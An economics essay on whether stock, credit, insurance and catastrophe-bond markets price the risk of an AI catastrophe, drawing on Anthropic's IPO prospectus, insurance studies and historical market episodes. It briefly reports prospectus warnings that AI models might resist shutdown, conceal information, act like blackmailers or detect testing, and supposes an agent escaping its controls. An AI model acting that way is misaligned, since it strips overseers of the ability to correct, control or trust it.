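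This fits the idea that investors in chipmakers care mainly about chip orders. It is weak evidence that they dismissed the danger, because Nvidia would not have to pay for damage done by OpenAI's agents. The shares of banks, insurers and other companies that might bear such losses would be a better test.

### What a prospectus warning proves

Anthropic's prospectus gave far more space to risk than that of SpaceX, which owns xAI and sold shares in June. In the main body of Anthropic's draft, risks filled about 80 of the 261 pages and its business filled 48. SpaceX gave risks about 38 of 277 pages. CBS News counted 93 pages of risks out of 335 in the version Anthropic published in October, or 28%, which is twice SpaceX's share.

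Some of the warnings are unusual. Anthropic wrote that its models might resist shutdown, conceal information or behave in ways resembling blackmail. They might also recognise when someone is testing them, which would limit what the company can learn about their safety. If models help to build their successors, they could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, and new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them properly. Other warnings, such as those about hackers, disloyal employees and lawsuits, would apply to almost any technology company.

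US securities law requires a company selling shares to describe the main factors that make them risky. If the prospectus leaves out something important and the shares fall, buyers can sue without proving that the company meant to mislead them. An extra warning has little downside and may defeat a later lawsuit, so lawyers include remote dangers along with likely ones. Anthropic also had less choice than most companies because its executives had often warned about AI in public, and a plaintiff could have quoted those warnings.

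A company would probably publish much the same warning whether it put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 5% or 0.005%, so we cannot infer its estimate from the warning. Companies may also have commercial motives for warning about risk. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks the large AI companies' calls for caution help them win over investors and keep out smaller rivals.

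Voluntary statements are somewhat better evidence of belief than legally required ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance of AI killing humanity within the next decade at more than 10%. That is one employee's view, and it does not show what the company or the people buying its shares believed.

### Trading since the listing

Anthropic had planned to charge at most $78 a share but raised the price to $83. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November (finanzen.at, *Why Anthropic Stock Is Falling Today*, 2026) and closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). They fell on each of the next three trading days. On 24 November they dropped below $83 for the first time (finanzen.at, *Why Anthropic Stock Fell Again*, 2026).

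The shares then recovered quickly. By 3 December they had reached a record close of $121.04, which valued Anthropic at around $1.6 trillion, according to the German article *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). Overnight they slipped to about $117 after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's revenue was almost 20% below its target.

Most explanations for these movements were commercial. The News International's *Anthropic stock drops after IPO as AI trade faces reality check* (2026) attributed the second-day fall partly to the shares' high valuation, roughly 40 times the past year's sales, and partly to reports that Apple was developing a competing AI agent. Some later demand will not depend on anyone's opinion of AI, because Anthropic joins the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December and JPMorgan expects funds that track the index to need more than $12 billion of its shares.

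The effect of a catastrophe risk could easily disappear in swings this large. Suppose investors see a yearly chance h of a disaster that would bankrupt Anthropic but leave them alive. For a company whose payouts grow steadily at a rate g, when investors require a return r, the share price is roughly

price = yearly payout ÷ (r − g + h)

If r − g is 4%, the shares are worth 25 times the yearly payout without the disaster risk and 20 times with a 1% risk. That 20% fall is smaller than the rise of more than 45% in Anthropic's actual shares in the nine days to 3 December. Nobody can simply compare prices before and after Anthropic published its warnings either, because the shares had no public price before then.

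### Why shareholders may ignore the risk

The risk of extinction gives savers no reason to prefer other investments to Anthropic's shares, because no investment would pay out after extinction. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) calls buying the shares "both perverse and sensible" for this reason. Refusing to buy would not make anyone safer either, because Anthropic sold roughly a billion shares and its research would not slow if one person left a hundred of them for someone else to buy.

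Many people cannot really avoid investing in AI. Khomyn estimates in her CNA commentary that about 44% of the value of a fund tracking the S&P 500 depends on how well AI does. She argues that disclosure works when investors can price a risk and choose to avoid it, and she thinks they can do neither with catastrophic AI risk.

The harm a company does to others can lower its share price only so far, because the company cannot pay out more than it is worth and limited liability means shareholders do not have to cover the rest. If a company is worth $1.6 trillion, a safety measure that cut the damage from an accident from $20 trillion to $2 trillion would greatly benefit society but add nothing to the share price.

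Limited liability can make a harmful gamble profitable. Suppose releasing a new model would earn shareholders $50 billion but carries a 0.5% chance of the $20 trillion accident. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the release is bad for society. But shareholders face only a 0.5% chance of losing $1.6 trillion, an expected loss of $8 billion, so their expected gain is about $42 billion.

Investors who own shares across the whole market have more reason to care, because the accident would also damage the other companies in their portfolios. They might use their votes to press for more caution. But selling their shares in the dangerous company would not protect their other holdings, so their concern need not lower its share price.

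### Buying AI shares out of fear

Fear of AI may even push AI share prices up. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) considers people who fear losing their income to a singularity, which it defines as a sudden jump in AI productivity that makes the economy richer and ordinary households poorer. Households cannot insure their wages against this, and founders and early investors hold much of the AI wealth privately, so publicly traded AI shares are the closest thing to protection that households can buy.

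In the main example, a singularity increases total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, leaving the household 25% poorer. AI companies' dividends become 3.2 times as large, while those of other companies grow by only 20%. With a risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to the household as before. AI shares pay the most when the household most needs the money, so the household will pay a high price for them. The table gives the price of each kind of share as a multiple of its yearly dividend.

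| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares, no extinction risk | Other shares, no extinction risk | AI shares, if 1 in 5 singularities kills everyone | Other shares, if 1 in 5 singularities kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 12.0 |

For a given chance of a singularity, extinction risk makes AI shares cheaper. But if the yearly chance of a singularity rises from 0.1% to 1%, and one in five singularities would cause extinction, the yearly risk of extinction rises from 0.02% to 0.2% and AI shares still double in price relative to their dividends. AI shares could therefore boom while investors were becoming more afraid of extinction.

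In Chen's model, extinction risk also narrows the price gap between AI shares and other shares, because extinction replaces some of the futures in which AI shares would have paid most. Extinction risk normally cancels out in a comparison of two prices, but only if extinction is equally likely whichever asset would have done better.

The model could explain high prices, but it does not show that investors think this way. The Nasdaq has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which fits the theory, but faster profit growth at technology companies could also explain that. Most of the premium depends on households being unable to buy privately held AI wealth. Anthropic's listing let them buy some of that wealth, so more such listings should reduce the premium if the theory is right.

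AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen warns in a preface that one of its results is incorrect as written. That result is about households blocking AI development that would benefit society overall. The share prices in the table do not depend on it.

### Options and credit spreads

Option prices would provide better evidence about catastrophe because they can isolate very bad outcomes. Suppose a share index stands at 100. A one-year put option that pays out if the index falls below 50 costs $0.30, and one that pays out below 45 costs $0.25. Buying the first and selling the second costs $0.05 and brings in $5 if the index ends the year below 45. These prices imply a roughly 1% chance of such a fall. The true chance is probably lower, since people will pay extra for protection against a crash.

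Researchers could track such figures around safety news and compare companies that an AI accident would hurt with those it would not. They will have little history for Anthropic, because its options could begin trading only after its November listing.

Another possibility is to look at credit spreads, the extra interest that borrowers pay compared with a government. If lenders see a 2% yearly chance of default and expect to lose 60% of their money in a default, they need about 1.2 percentage points of extra interest to break even. Lenders don't share in the profits of an AI boom, so excitement about those profits should affect bond prices less than share prices.

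Khomyn reports that AI companies had issued about $466 billion of bonds in 2026 by the time Anthropic published its prospectus, more than four times the previous year's pace. Nearly half of the year's $80 billion in data-centre bonds had speculative, or "junk", ratings. She also warns that credit ratings do not account for many AI borrowers defaulting at once. Disappointing sales could cause such defaults as easily as an accident could, so a wider yield spread on AI bonds would not by itself show that investors fear a catastrophe.

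Andrews and Farboodi came fairly close to this kind of test. They looked at the cost of insuring against a US government default around AI model releases and found no clear pattern. But new models are often good commercial news, and the risk of a government default is a poor measure of what a power company would lose if AI agents attacked it. A better study would use options and credit spreads for companies that AI might harm, on days with safety news but no news about AI spending.

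A sharp rise in good forecasters' estimates of a severe AI-run cyberattack would suggest underpricing if the cost of insuring against defaults by exposed banks and power companies did not change. If lenders charged AI developers with poor safety records more than equally creditworthy rivals, that would be evidence against underpricing, at least for accidents small enough that the developer could pay for the damage.

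## Insurance and liability

Shareholders can ignore most of the damage an AI company does to other people, but an insurer that has promised to pay for that damage cannot. The premium for covering an AI disaster would therefore be the most direct market price for the risk, but no such price exists for a catastrophe. A leading specialist policy pays at most $50 million, and most of the AI losses that insurers might have to cover fall under ordinary business policies with no extra charge for AI. Liability law does not provide a price for catastrophe either, because a court cannot collect more from a developer than the developer owns.

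### What a premium reveals

Suppose an insurer charges $1 million a year for a policy that pays $50 million if an AI system causes a serious accident. The insurer would lose money on average if the yearly chance of a full payout were above 2%. Its own estimate must be lower than that, because the premium also has to cover its costs and profit. If those take 35% of the premium, the estimate can be at most 1.3%. If the insurer also expects $300,000 a year in smaller claims, the limit falls to 0.7%.

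The premium does not reflect losses above the policy limit. With a $50 million limit, the insurer pays the same amount whether an accident does $60 million of damage or $2 trillion. To see how insurers price the larger accident, we would need the premium for cover that starts paying only above, say, $10 billion. A liability policy also pays only if the customer is legally responsible, so if courts would hold the developer liable for half of all accidents, the premium reflects half of the risk.

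Premiums can also make a risk look larger than it is. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies that each pay $1 million and each have a 1% yearly chance of a claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and rarely more than 130, so it can charge little more than $10,000 a policy. But if all 10,000 customers use the same AI model, which has a 1% yearly chance of failing everywhere at once, the insurer must have $10 billion ready. If investors want an 8% yearly return on that money, the price rises to about $90,000 a policy. Dividing that premium by the payout would give a 9% chance of a claim, although the chance is still 1%.

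AI insurers could face many claims at once because their customers rely on so few suppliers. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, cite an estimate that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supply more than 80% of the models that businesses build on. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. He was much more worried about a fault in one widely used model causing thousands of claims at the same time.

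### Exclusions and low limits

By November 2025, three large US insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard business policies. Berkley's wording would exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes the standard wording most US commercial insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability coverage for injuries, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI. The National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes two narrower versions, one for harms such as defamation and the other for a company's products and completed work.

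Insurers had filed 2,369 of these exclusions in 49 states by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, which nevertheless describes their rollout as limited. AIG told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. The filings show that insurers want the option of withdrawing coverage, which is weaker evidence than withdrawing it would be. They also provide little evidence about catastrophic risk, since an insurer might exclude chatbot defamation even if it thought an AI disaster impossible.

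Cyber insurers, by contrast, have mostly added wording that explicitly covers AI, though the amounts can be small. In an example from Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), a customer with $5 million of cyber cover might get only $500,000 for an AI claim. Some cyber insurers also exclude events in which one AI failure hits many customers at once. That exclusion is more informative about catastrophic risk than the general ones because it removes the kind of loss most likely to become a catastrophe while leaving ordinary mistakes covered.

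Insurers and brokers disagree about whether to exclude AI. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Marsh, the largest broker, wrote to leading insurers that exclusions would be a backward step and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere. Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so Marsh has an interest in keeping it available.

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), sells a policy that covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest AI companies would like billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

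Anthropic gave investors a similar account in its prospectus. It wrote that any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, may lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that Anthropic might be unable to buy some AI cover at any price. The National Law Review compares this with the early years of cyber insurance. An insurer may know the odds but lack the capacity to pay the claims. If it lacks expertise, it does not know what to charge.

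Lack of expertise alone can prevent a sale, even when neither side has made a demonstrable mistake. Suppose an underwriter thinks the yearly chance of a $50 million loss could be anything from 0.1% to 5%. The break-even premium is then between $50,000 and $2.5 million, and a cautious underwriter will ask for a figure near the top. A developer that puts the chance at 0.5% values the cover at about $250,000 and declines.

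AI makes such wide ranges likely. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles about every four months, so claims from a year ago come from agents that could handle tasks only about one-eighth as long. Capability tests do not make up for the lack of relevant claims data. According to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argues that most of these tests measure accuracy on fixed sets of questions, which is not what an underwriter needs to know. An insurer's refusal to quote is good evidence of this ambiguity, but it does not show whether the insurer thinks the danger is large or small.

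### Silent cover

Under silent cover, an insurer may have to pay for AI losses because the policy neither mentions nor excludes them. The insurer has taken on the risk without charging for it. If two otherwise identical firms buy the same liability policy, but only one lets AI agents move money without supervision, an insurer that never asks about AI will charge both the same premium. The riskier firm then has no financial reason to be more careful.

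Charging nothing for the risk is the clearest case of underpricing in the insurance market, because any benchmark above zero implies a higher price. Insurers partly correct this for small, frequent losses by raising premiums after they pay claims, but they would have no such claims to learn from before a first catastrophe. Policy limits cap what insurers would have to pay, but they don't limit the damage to everyone else.

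The figure that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent became widely known through the July 2026 study by Trout and colleagues, who took it from an Aon fact sheet. The Hindustan Times article also credits Aon, so these sources all repeat one estimate. It is hard to see how anyone could measure the share precisely, since Trout and colleagues also report that many insurers do not ask customers about AI and have no data on their exposure.

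The study combines market surveys, legal cases, the history of earlier insurance markets and its own calculations. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five said it had mature controls for autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues think this suggests underwriters are too relaxed. But the surveys covered different groups, and controls can be adequate without being mature.

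Trout and colleagues also estimate that reported AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. But the worst cases became more serious, from an invented airline refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025. They warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. If the pattern is real, average losses could look reassuring while the chance of a very large loss grew.

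The study's catastrophe case is a disaster that does about $100 billion of direct damage and then costs the US economy several trillion dollars over five years, as insurers withdraw cover and businesses stop using AI. It bases this on analogies with the attacks of 11 September 2001 and with older scenarios for cyber-attacks, and gives no probability. By the study's figures, the 2001 attacks destroyed about $56 billion in lives and property, in 2026 dollars, and cost about $150 billion in total. At that ratio, $100 billion of direct damage would mean a total of about $270 billion. A total in the trillions therefore depends on the cyber scenarios, or on the economy relying much more heavily on AI than it did on anything the 2001 attacks disrupted.

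The company behind the study, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has a commercial interest in its conclusions. The start-up, where Trout works, certifies and insures AI agents, so it gains if businesses lose faith in their existing policies. Fortune (2025) reports that one of its founders was an early Anthropic employee and another was chief operating officer of METR, which tests AI models. The study's 37 authors include one researcher from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and several people from insurers and brokers, but they did not all endorse every claim.

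PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the insurance industry call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. That criticism is reasonable for the trillion-dollar scenario but less convincing for silent cover, which insurers are already rewriting policies to remove. There is also some evidence of real losses. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, cites a survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI.

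### Damage beyond a developer's means

US consumers filed about 800 lawsuits over AI in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before, according to the study. Most known cases concern limited harms. A Minnesota solar company, for example, is seeking at least $110 million from Google over false statements in AI-generated search results. But Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Courts normally award damages for harm that has already happened, so a case about future danger is harder to win.

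A 1996 US law largely shields websites from claims over what their users post. A report by Moody's Analytics argues that the law may protect AI companies less, because their systems contribute to the content. But even a fully liable developer may be judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay what a court orders.

A firm with $500 billion of assets that causes a $2 trillion loss can pay at most a quarter of it. If the yearly chance of that loss is 0.5%, the expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the firm's expected bill is only $2.5 billion, so it will turn down some safety measures that cost less than the expected damage they would prevent.

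A quarter may be too optimistic. Much of an AI company's value lies in the profits investors expect from its models, and those expectations would probably collapse after a catastrophe. Victims could claim Anthropic's cash and computers, for instance, but not the value investors had placed on its future profits.

The limit on what a firm can lose also reduces its demand for insurance. At a price equal to the expected damage, full cover against the $2 trillion loss would cost $10 billion a year, whereas an uninsured firm would expect to pay $2.5 billion. Only the first $500 billion of cover protects the firm's own assets, and the rest protects other people. Few developers would therefore buy trillions of dollars of cover voluntarily, even if insurers could supply it. The externality is thus part of the reason that there is no market for insurance against very large losses.

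### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston who co-wrote the study, has proposed making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When a developer's system causes a smaller accident that could have become much worse, courts would add punitive damages to the compensation for the actual harm. The added amount would reflect the damage that the developer had risked but could not have been made to pay for.

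In the example above, the public would bear $1.5 trillion of a $2 trillion loss, an expected cost of $7.5 billion a year. Suppose there is also a 25% chance each year of a revealing near miss, such as an AI agent that escapes its controls and does $100 million of damage before engineers stop it. Punitive damages of $30 billion for each near miss would add $7.5 billion a year to the developer's $2.5 billion of expected ordinary liability, bringing the total to $10 billion, the full expected damage.

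A court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen. In this example, an estimate of 0.5% gives an award of $30 billion, but 0.05% would give $3 billion and 5% would give $300 billion. Weil's proposal therefore needs the same benchmark that economists and forecasters have been unable to agree on. It would also need changes in the law. US courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour. In 2003 the Supreme Court also said that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the $30 billion award is 300 times the compensation.

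Large awards would give developers a strong reason to hide near misses. Trout and colleagues say such concealment already happens in cyber insurance, where companies sometimes consult lawyers before engineers and hide what investigators find. Mandatory incident reporting would reduce the problem. Weil's approach is also weaker if near misses are rare, and a developer whose only serious accident was the catastrophe would never pay under it.

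Insurers also object to punitive damages because unpredictable awards make liability harder to cover. Some scholars would limit or ban punitive damages for that reason. That would help developers buy insurance but remove the part of the penalty meant to make them pay for the largest risks.

### Compulsory insurance

Governments could require developers to insure against damage they could not pay for themselves. They already impose similar requirements on nuclear plants and offshore drilling. Insurers would have their own money at stake, so they would have a reason to inspect developers and charge the more dangerous ones higher premiums. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, says an insurer could sometimes use an internal safety report to refuse cover for a company's directors, which would give the directors a personal reason to act on the report.

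Insurance has helped make other activities safer. In the mid-1980s, after premiums rose, US malpractice insurers and anaesthetists began pooling claims data to find out what was harming patients. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who followed the resulting advice. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, deaths linked to anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100,000, though better equipment and training also contributed. AI insurers have no past catastrophe to learn from, while anaesthetists had thousands of past claims.

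Private insurers could not cover the whole $2 trillion example loss. Trout and colleagues expect losses in the low tens of billions to strain insurers, and consider anything above $50 billion almost uninsurable without government help. A legal minimum of $50 billion in coverage would pay for 2.5% of the example loss, but it would create a price where none exists now and might bring in inspectors who could prevent larger accidents too. If insurers refused to provide that much coverage, the requirement would effectively ban frontier development.

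### Government backstops

Governments sometimes agree to pay part of the cost of disasters too large for private insurers. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident, nuclear operators together pay up to about $13 billion more, and the government backs the rest. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a similar arrangement for AI losses and introduce it in stages.

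A backstop like this can contain a large subsidy. Suppose AI companies and their insurers paid the first $13.5 billion of a $2 trillion accident and the government paid the rest. If the chance of such an accident were 0.5% a year, the government's expected cost would be $9.9 billion a year. If the government charged no fee, that amount would be a subsidy to the industry, and developers would have less to lose from an accident than under ordinary liability.

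The table compares this arrangement with the others, assuming the developer has $500 billion in assets and insurers charge only the expected loss.

| Arrangement | Who pays for a $2 trillion accident | AI industry's expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developer able to pay everything | Developer, $2 trillion | $10 billion |
| Ordinary liability | Developer, $500 billion; public, $1.5 trillion | $2.5 billion |
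| Compulsory cover of $50 billion | Developer, $500 billion; insurer, $50 billion; public, $1.45 trillion | $2.75 billion |
| Near-miss damages of $30 billion | Developer, $500 billion; public, $1.5 trillion | $10 billion |
| Free nuclear-style backstop | AI industry and insurers, $13.5 billion; government, the rest | $0.07 billion |

Trout and colleagues point out that the nuclear scheme has so far earned the US government a modest profit. It could still be a subsidy, because a guarantee against a rare disaster costs almost nothing until the disaster happens. Congress created the US terrorism scheme after insurers withdrew cover following the 2001 attacks. Trout and colleagues call that scheme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard, meaning that people take more risk when someone else will pay for the damage.

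They support a backstop for AI anyway, partly because the government would probably have to rescue victims and essential businesses after a catastrophe, whatever it had promised. AI developers already benefit from that unwritten guarantee and pay nothing for it. A written guarantee would let the government demand safety measures and fees in return. In the example, a fee of $9.9 billion a year would make the industry face the full expected damage again. The fee would be a political decision instead of a market price, but people could compare it with forecasts.

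The nuclear model may also be hard to copy because so few companies build frontier AI. Nuclear operators spread the cost of the second layer across dozens of reactors, but five AI developers splitting the same $13 billion would each owe $2.6 billion. The largest developers could pay that, but they might object to paying for a rival's accident. Sharing the cost would, however, give them a reason to watch each other's safety practices.

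### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond lets investors act as insurers. They hand over money, which a separate company keeps in safe assets, and in return the AI developer pays them a yearly sum called a coupon. If a specified disaster happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, which is used to pay for the damage. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends. Because the money is set aside at the start, the bond can pay victims even if the developer goes bankrupt.

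Weil also co-wrote AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), which proposes such bonds for AI. It assumes that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would demand a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million in bonds. The paper suggests that the market could later grow to several billion dollars. Even $500 million would cover only 0.025% of a $2 trillion loss, so at first the bonds would be more useful for revealing information than for compensating victims.

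The coupon would not translate directly into a probability. In the proposal,

coupon = expected loss + m × expected loss

where m is the extra payment that investors want for taking an uncertain risk. Past catastrophe bonds suggest that m is about 2 to 5, and the proposal uses 4 to 6 for AI. A 12% coupon could therefore mean an expected loss of 4% a year if m is 2, or 1.7% if m is 6. Investors would also want more because an AI disaster would probably hurt their technology shares at the same time.

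Comparisons between bonds would be more informative than the level of any one coupon. If one developer had to pay 14% and another 10% for bonds with the same terms, investors would probably think the first was more dangerous. If both coupons rose after an AI incident while those on hurricane bonds did not change, that would suggest investors had become more worried about AI. Under the proposal, part of each coupon would also depend on how independent auditors scored the developer's safety practices, and that part would reflect the auditors' views rather than the investors'.

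The bonds would need a clear rule for when to pay. Paying only after a court awards damages would be accurate but slow. Paying when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI gaining control of a certain amount of computing power, would be faster, but the event might be harmless. Paying based on total losses across the industry would avoid arguments about which company was responsible, but it would weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

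Apparently no AI catastrophe bond had traded by July 2026, when Trout and colleagues still described the idea as worth exploring. They point out that developers know far more about their systems than investors do, and that someone would have to pay for a detailed assessment before any sale. Catastrophe bonds are also expensive because investors must put up the full amount in advance, and even in the more established cyber market these bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover. Developers may also have little interest in them, because a 12% coupon is six times the proposal's expected loss and much of the benefit would go to victims whom the developer could not otherwise have paid.

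The proposal argues that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But they might also fail to sell because investors found the risk impossible to assess. A successful sale would be more informative, because investors would have risked their own money on an estimate.

It would be evidence of underpricing if insurers' own models showed large losses from AI agents, yet the insurers kept renewing policies for heavy users of those agents at the same premiums as for similar firms that used none. If several well-funded insurers competed to sell developers tens of billions of dollars of catastrophe cover at low premiums, without a government guarantee, that would be evidence against underpricing for losses up to that size.

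## Earlier disasters and whether markets foresaw them

No AI catastrophe has happened yet to show whether investors priced the risk correctly, and their record on earlier disasters is mixed. Most European bond prices barely moved until a week before the First World War, but investors began selling German bonds more than six years before the Second. Stable prices are therefore only weak evidence that a danger is small.

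### The two world wars

The crisis that led to the First World War began with the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914. *Earning from History?* (Ferguson, 2008) gives weekly government bond yields for that summer. These yields should have risen if investors feared inflation or default.

| Government bonds | 26 June | 24 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33% | 3.33% | 3.55% |
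| France | 3.59% | 3.69% | 3.64% |
| Germany | 3.90% | 3.95% | 4.11% |
| Russia | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.24% |
| Austria | 4.71% | 5.00% | 5.13% |

If investors had expected a great war to halve the value of British bonds, a ten-percentage-point rise in the chance of war should have lowered the price by 5% and raised the yield from 3.33% to about 3.5%. Four weeks after the assassination, the yield was still 3.33%. The assumed loss of half was about right, since investors who kept their British bonds had lost 46% after inflation by 1920.

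Investors knew that a great war would be ruinous. Ferguson (2005) notes in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market* that *The Economist* thought this "obvious". But several crises over Morocco and the Balkans had passed without a general war, and London bond prices had hardly reacted to them.

Investors in the 1930s remembered the outbreak of war in 1914. German bonds fell in London almost from the day Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and French bonds began to slide in 1935. Shares in the British arms maker Vickers rose fivefold between 1933 and 1936. Ferguson concludes that investors priced in the war at least one year ahead, and perhaps three. *Using Markets to Measure Pre-War Threat Assessments* (2006) finds that Nordic bond yields also reflected a rising risk of war, although historians had long claimed that few people there expected it.

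Investors who foresaw the war did not necessarily know what to buy. The experience of 1914 made American shares look like the best refuge, but British shares did better. Commenting on Ferguson's paper, the economist Barry Eichengreen suggests that fear had already pushed British prices down, while Americans underestimated the chance that their country would join the war.

### When surprise is not a mistake

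*Market anticipations of conflict onsets* (Chadefaux, 2017) used government bond yields to estimate how likely investors thought war was before conflicts between 1816 and 2007. Investors tended to underestimate the risk and to be surprised when fighting began, and they did not improve over the period.

A sharp fall in bond prices when war breaks out does not by itself prove that the earlier price was wrong. Suppose ten countries each face a 10% chance of a war that would cut the value of their bonds from 100 to 50. A fair price beforehand is 95. If one war breaks out, that country's bonds fall by 45 and the other nine countries' bonds rise by 5 each, so an investor who owns all ten breaks even. Someone who studied only the country at war would think investors had been badly wrong. *Pricing Conflict Risk* (Kapstein, Rexer and Rivera-Triviño, 2023) raises this issue with Chadefaux's conclusion.

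Investors also appear to respond to warnings. In *Wars, threats, and the sovereign bond market*, Federle, Greenwood and colleagues (2026) examined more than 300,000 monthly bond prices since 1822 and found that military threats alone lowered prices in the threatened countries. *The Economic Effects of Violent Conflict* finds that national stock markets were more likely to react positively than negatively when conflicts began, which suggests that investors had sometimes feared something worse.

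### Mortgage securities before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled mortgages and other debts and sold claims on the pools. The safest claims lost money only if a great many borrowers defaulted together, which was likely only in a severe slump. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) argue in *Economic Catastrophe Bonds* that many buyers relied on credit ratings, which summarised the average loss, and ignored the economic conditions in which losses would come.

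The timing of losses matters a good deal. Suppose two bonds each have a 1% yearly chance of becoming worthless, but one fails at random and the other fails only when people's consumption has fallen by 30%. With a risk aversion of 3, an extra dollar is worth about 2.9 times as much in that slump as in normal times, so investors should want about 1% a year for the random risk and 2.9% for the other. The two bonds could still have the same rating. Coval and colleagues found that many of these pooled securities paid far less than other investments with similar payoffs.

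Of the cases here, this one comes closest to measuring underpricing directly, because it has both an observed price and a benchmark. But the benchmark was another market price, so part of the gap could be due to the alternatives paying too much.

*Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2010) explains how ignoring a risk can make it larger. Suppose a pool of loans will pay $90 million in an ordinary slump but only $60 million in a rare crash. If investors overlook the crash, a bank can sell them $90 million of debt as safe when only $60 million is. When investors notice the danger, they rush back to traditional safe investments, and the debt's price falls sharply even if nobody bought it with borrowed money.

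Insurers' silent cover for AI losses fits this theory quite well, because they have probably sold more of it than if they had charged for the risk.

Eichengreen describes a theory called disaster myopia, in which lenders give a disaster less weight the longer ago it last happened. Competition can make this neglect worse, because careful lenders may feel they have to follow careless ones or lose customers to them.

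### Covid-19

China locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency a week later. The S&P 500 still reached a record high on 19 February, then fell 34% in less than five weeks. Ferguson (2020), in *1914 and 2020*, compares the pandemic with the First World War because both surprised most people despite many warnings.

Investors may have neglected the danger, or they may have reasonably expected officials to contain the virus as they had contained SARS in 2003. The size of the fall does not show which explanation is right. A company whose shares cost 25 times its yearly payout loses only about 4% of its value if it misses one payout, so the 34% fall was far larger than the lost profits from a short recession would justify. The index was back at its February level by August, after enormous support from governments and central banks.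 Shares may have been too expensive in February and then fallen too far in March.

### The Cold War

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Dow Jones index fell 1.85% that day on rumours, before he spoke, and another 2% the next day. During the crisis Kennedy talked of 200 million deaths.

If a nuclear war would have made shares worthless but not cash, a fall of about 4% means that investors thought the chance of war had risen by about four percentage points. If it would have made cash worthless too, selling shares gave no protection, and we can infer almost nothing from the small fall about how much investors feared war. Ferguson prefers the second explanation. The economist Hélène Rey replies that people who expected the world to end should have run down their savings.

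Some people may have saved less because they feared nuclear war. Pindyck and Wang (2009), in *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*, cite survey research by Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod, who found that people's beliefs about the chance of nuclear war affected how much they saved. Russett and Slemrod argued that this helped explain why Americans saved less than people elsewhere. Survey answers are weaker evidence than prices, however, because people who worry about war may save less for other reasons.

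### Catastrophe odds from share returns

Pindyck and Wang also tried to work out from ordinary market data how likely investors think a catastrophe is. In their model, shocks arrive at random and each destroys part of the economy's capital, which includes skills and know-how as well as buildings and machines. They chose the frequency and size of the shocks to match the pattern of monthly US share returns from 1947 to 2008. The chance of at least one shock destroying more than a fraction L of capital within T years is then

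P = 1 − e^(−λT(1 − L)^α)

where λ is 0.734 shocks a year and α, at 23.17, sets how quickly larger shocks become rarer. The formula gives a 57% chance of losing at least 15% of capital within fifty years, but less than a 1% chance of losing 30%.

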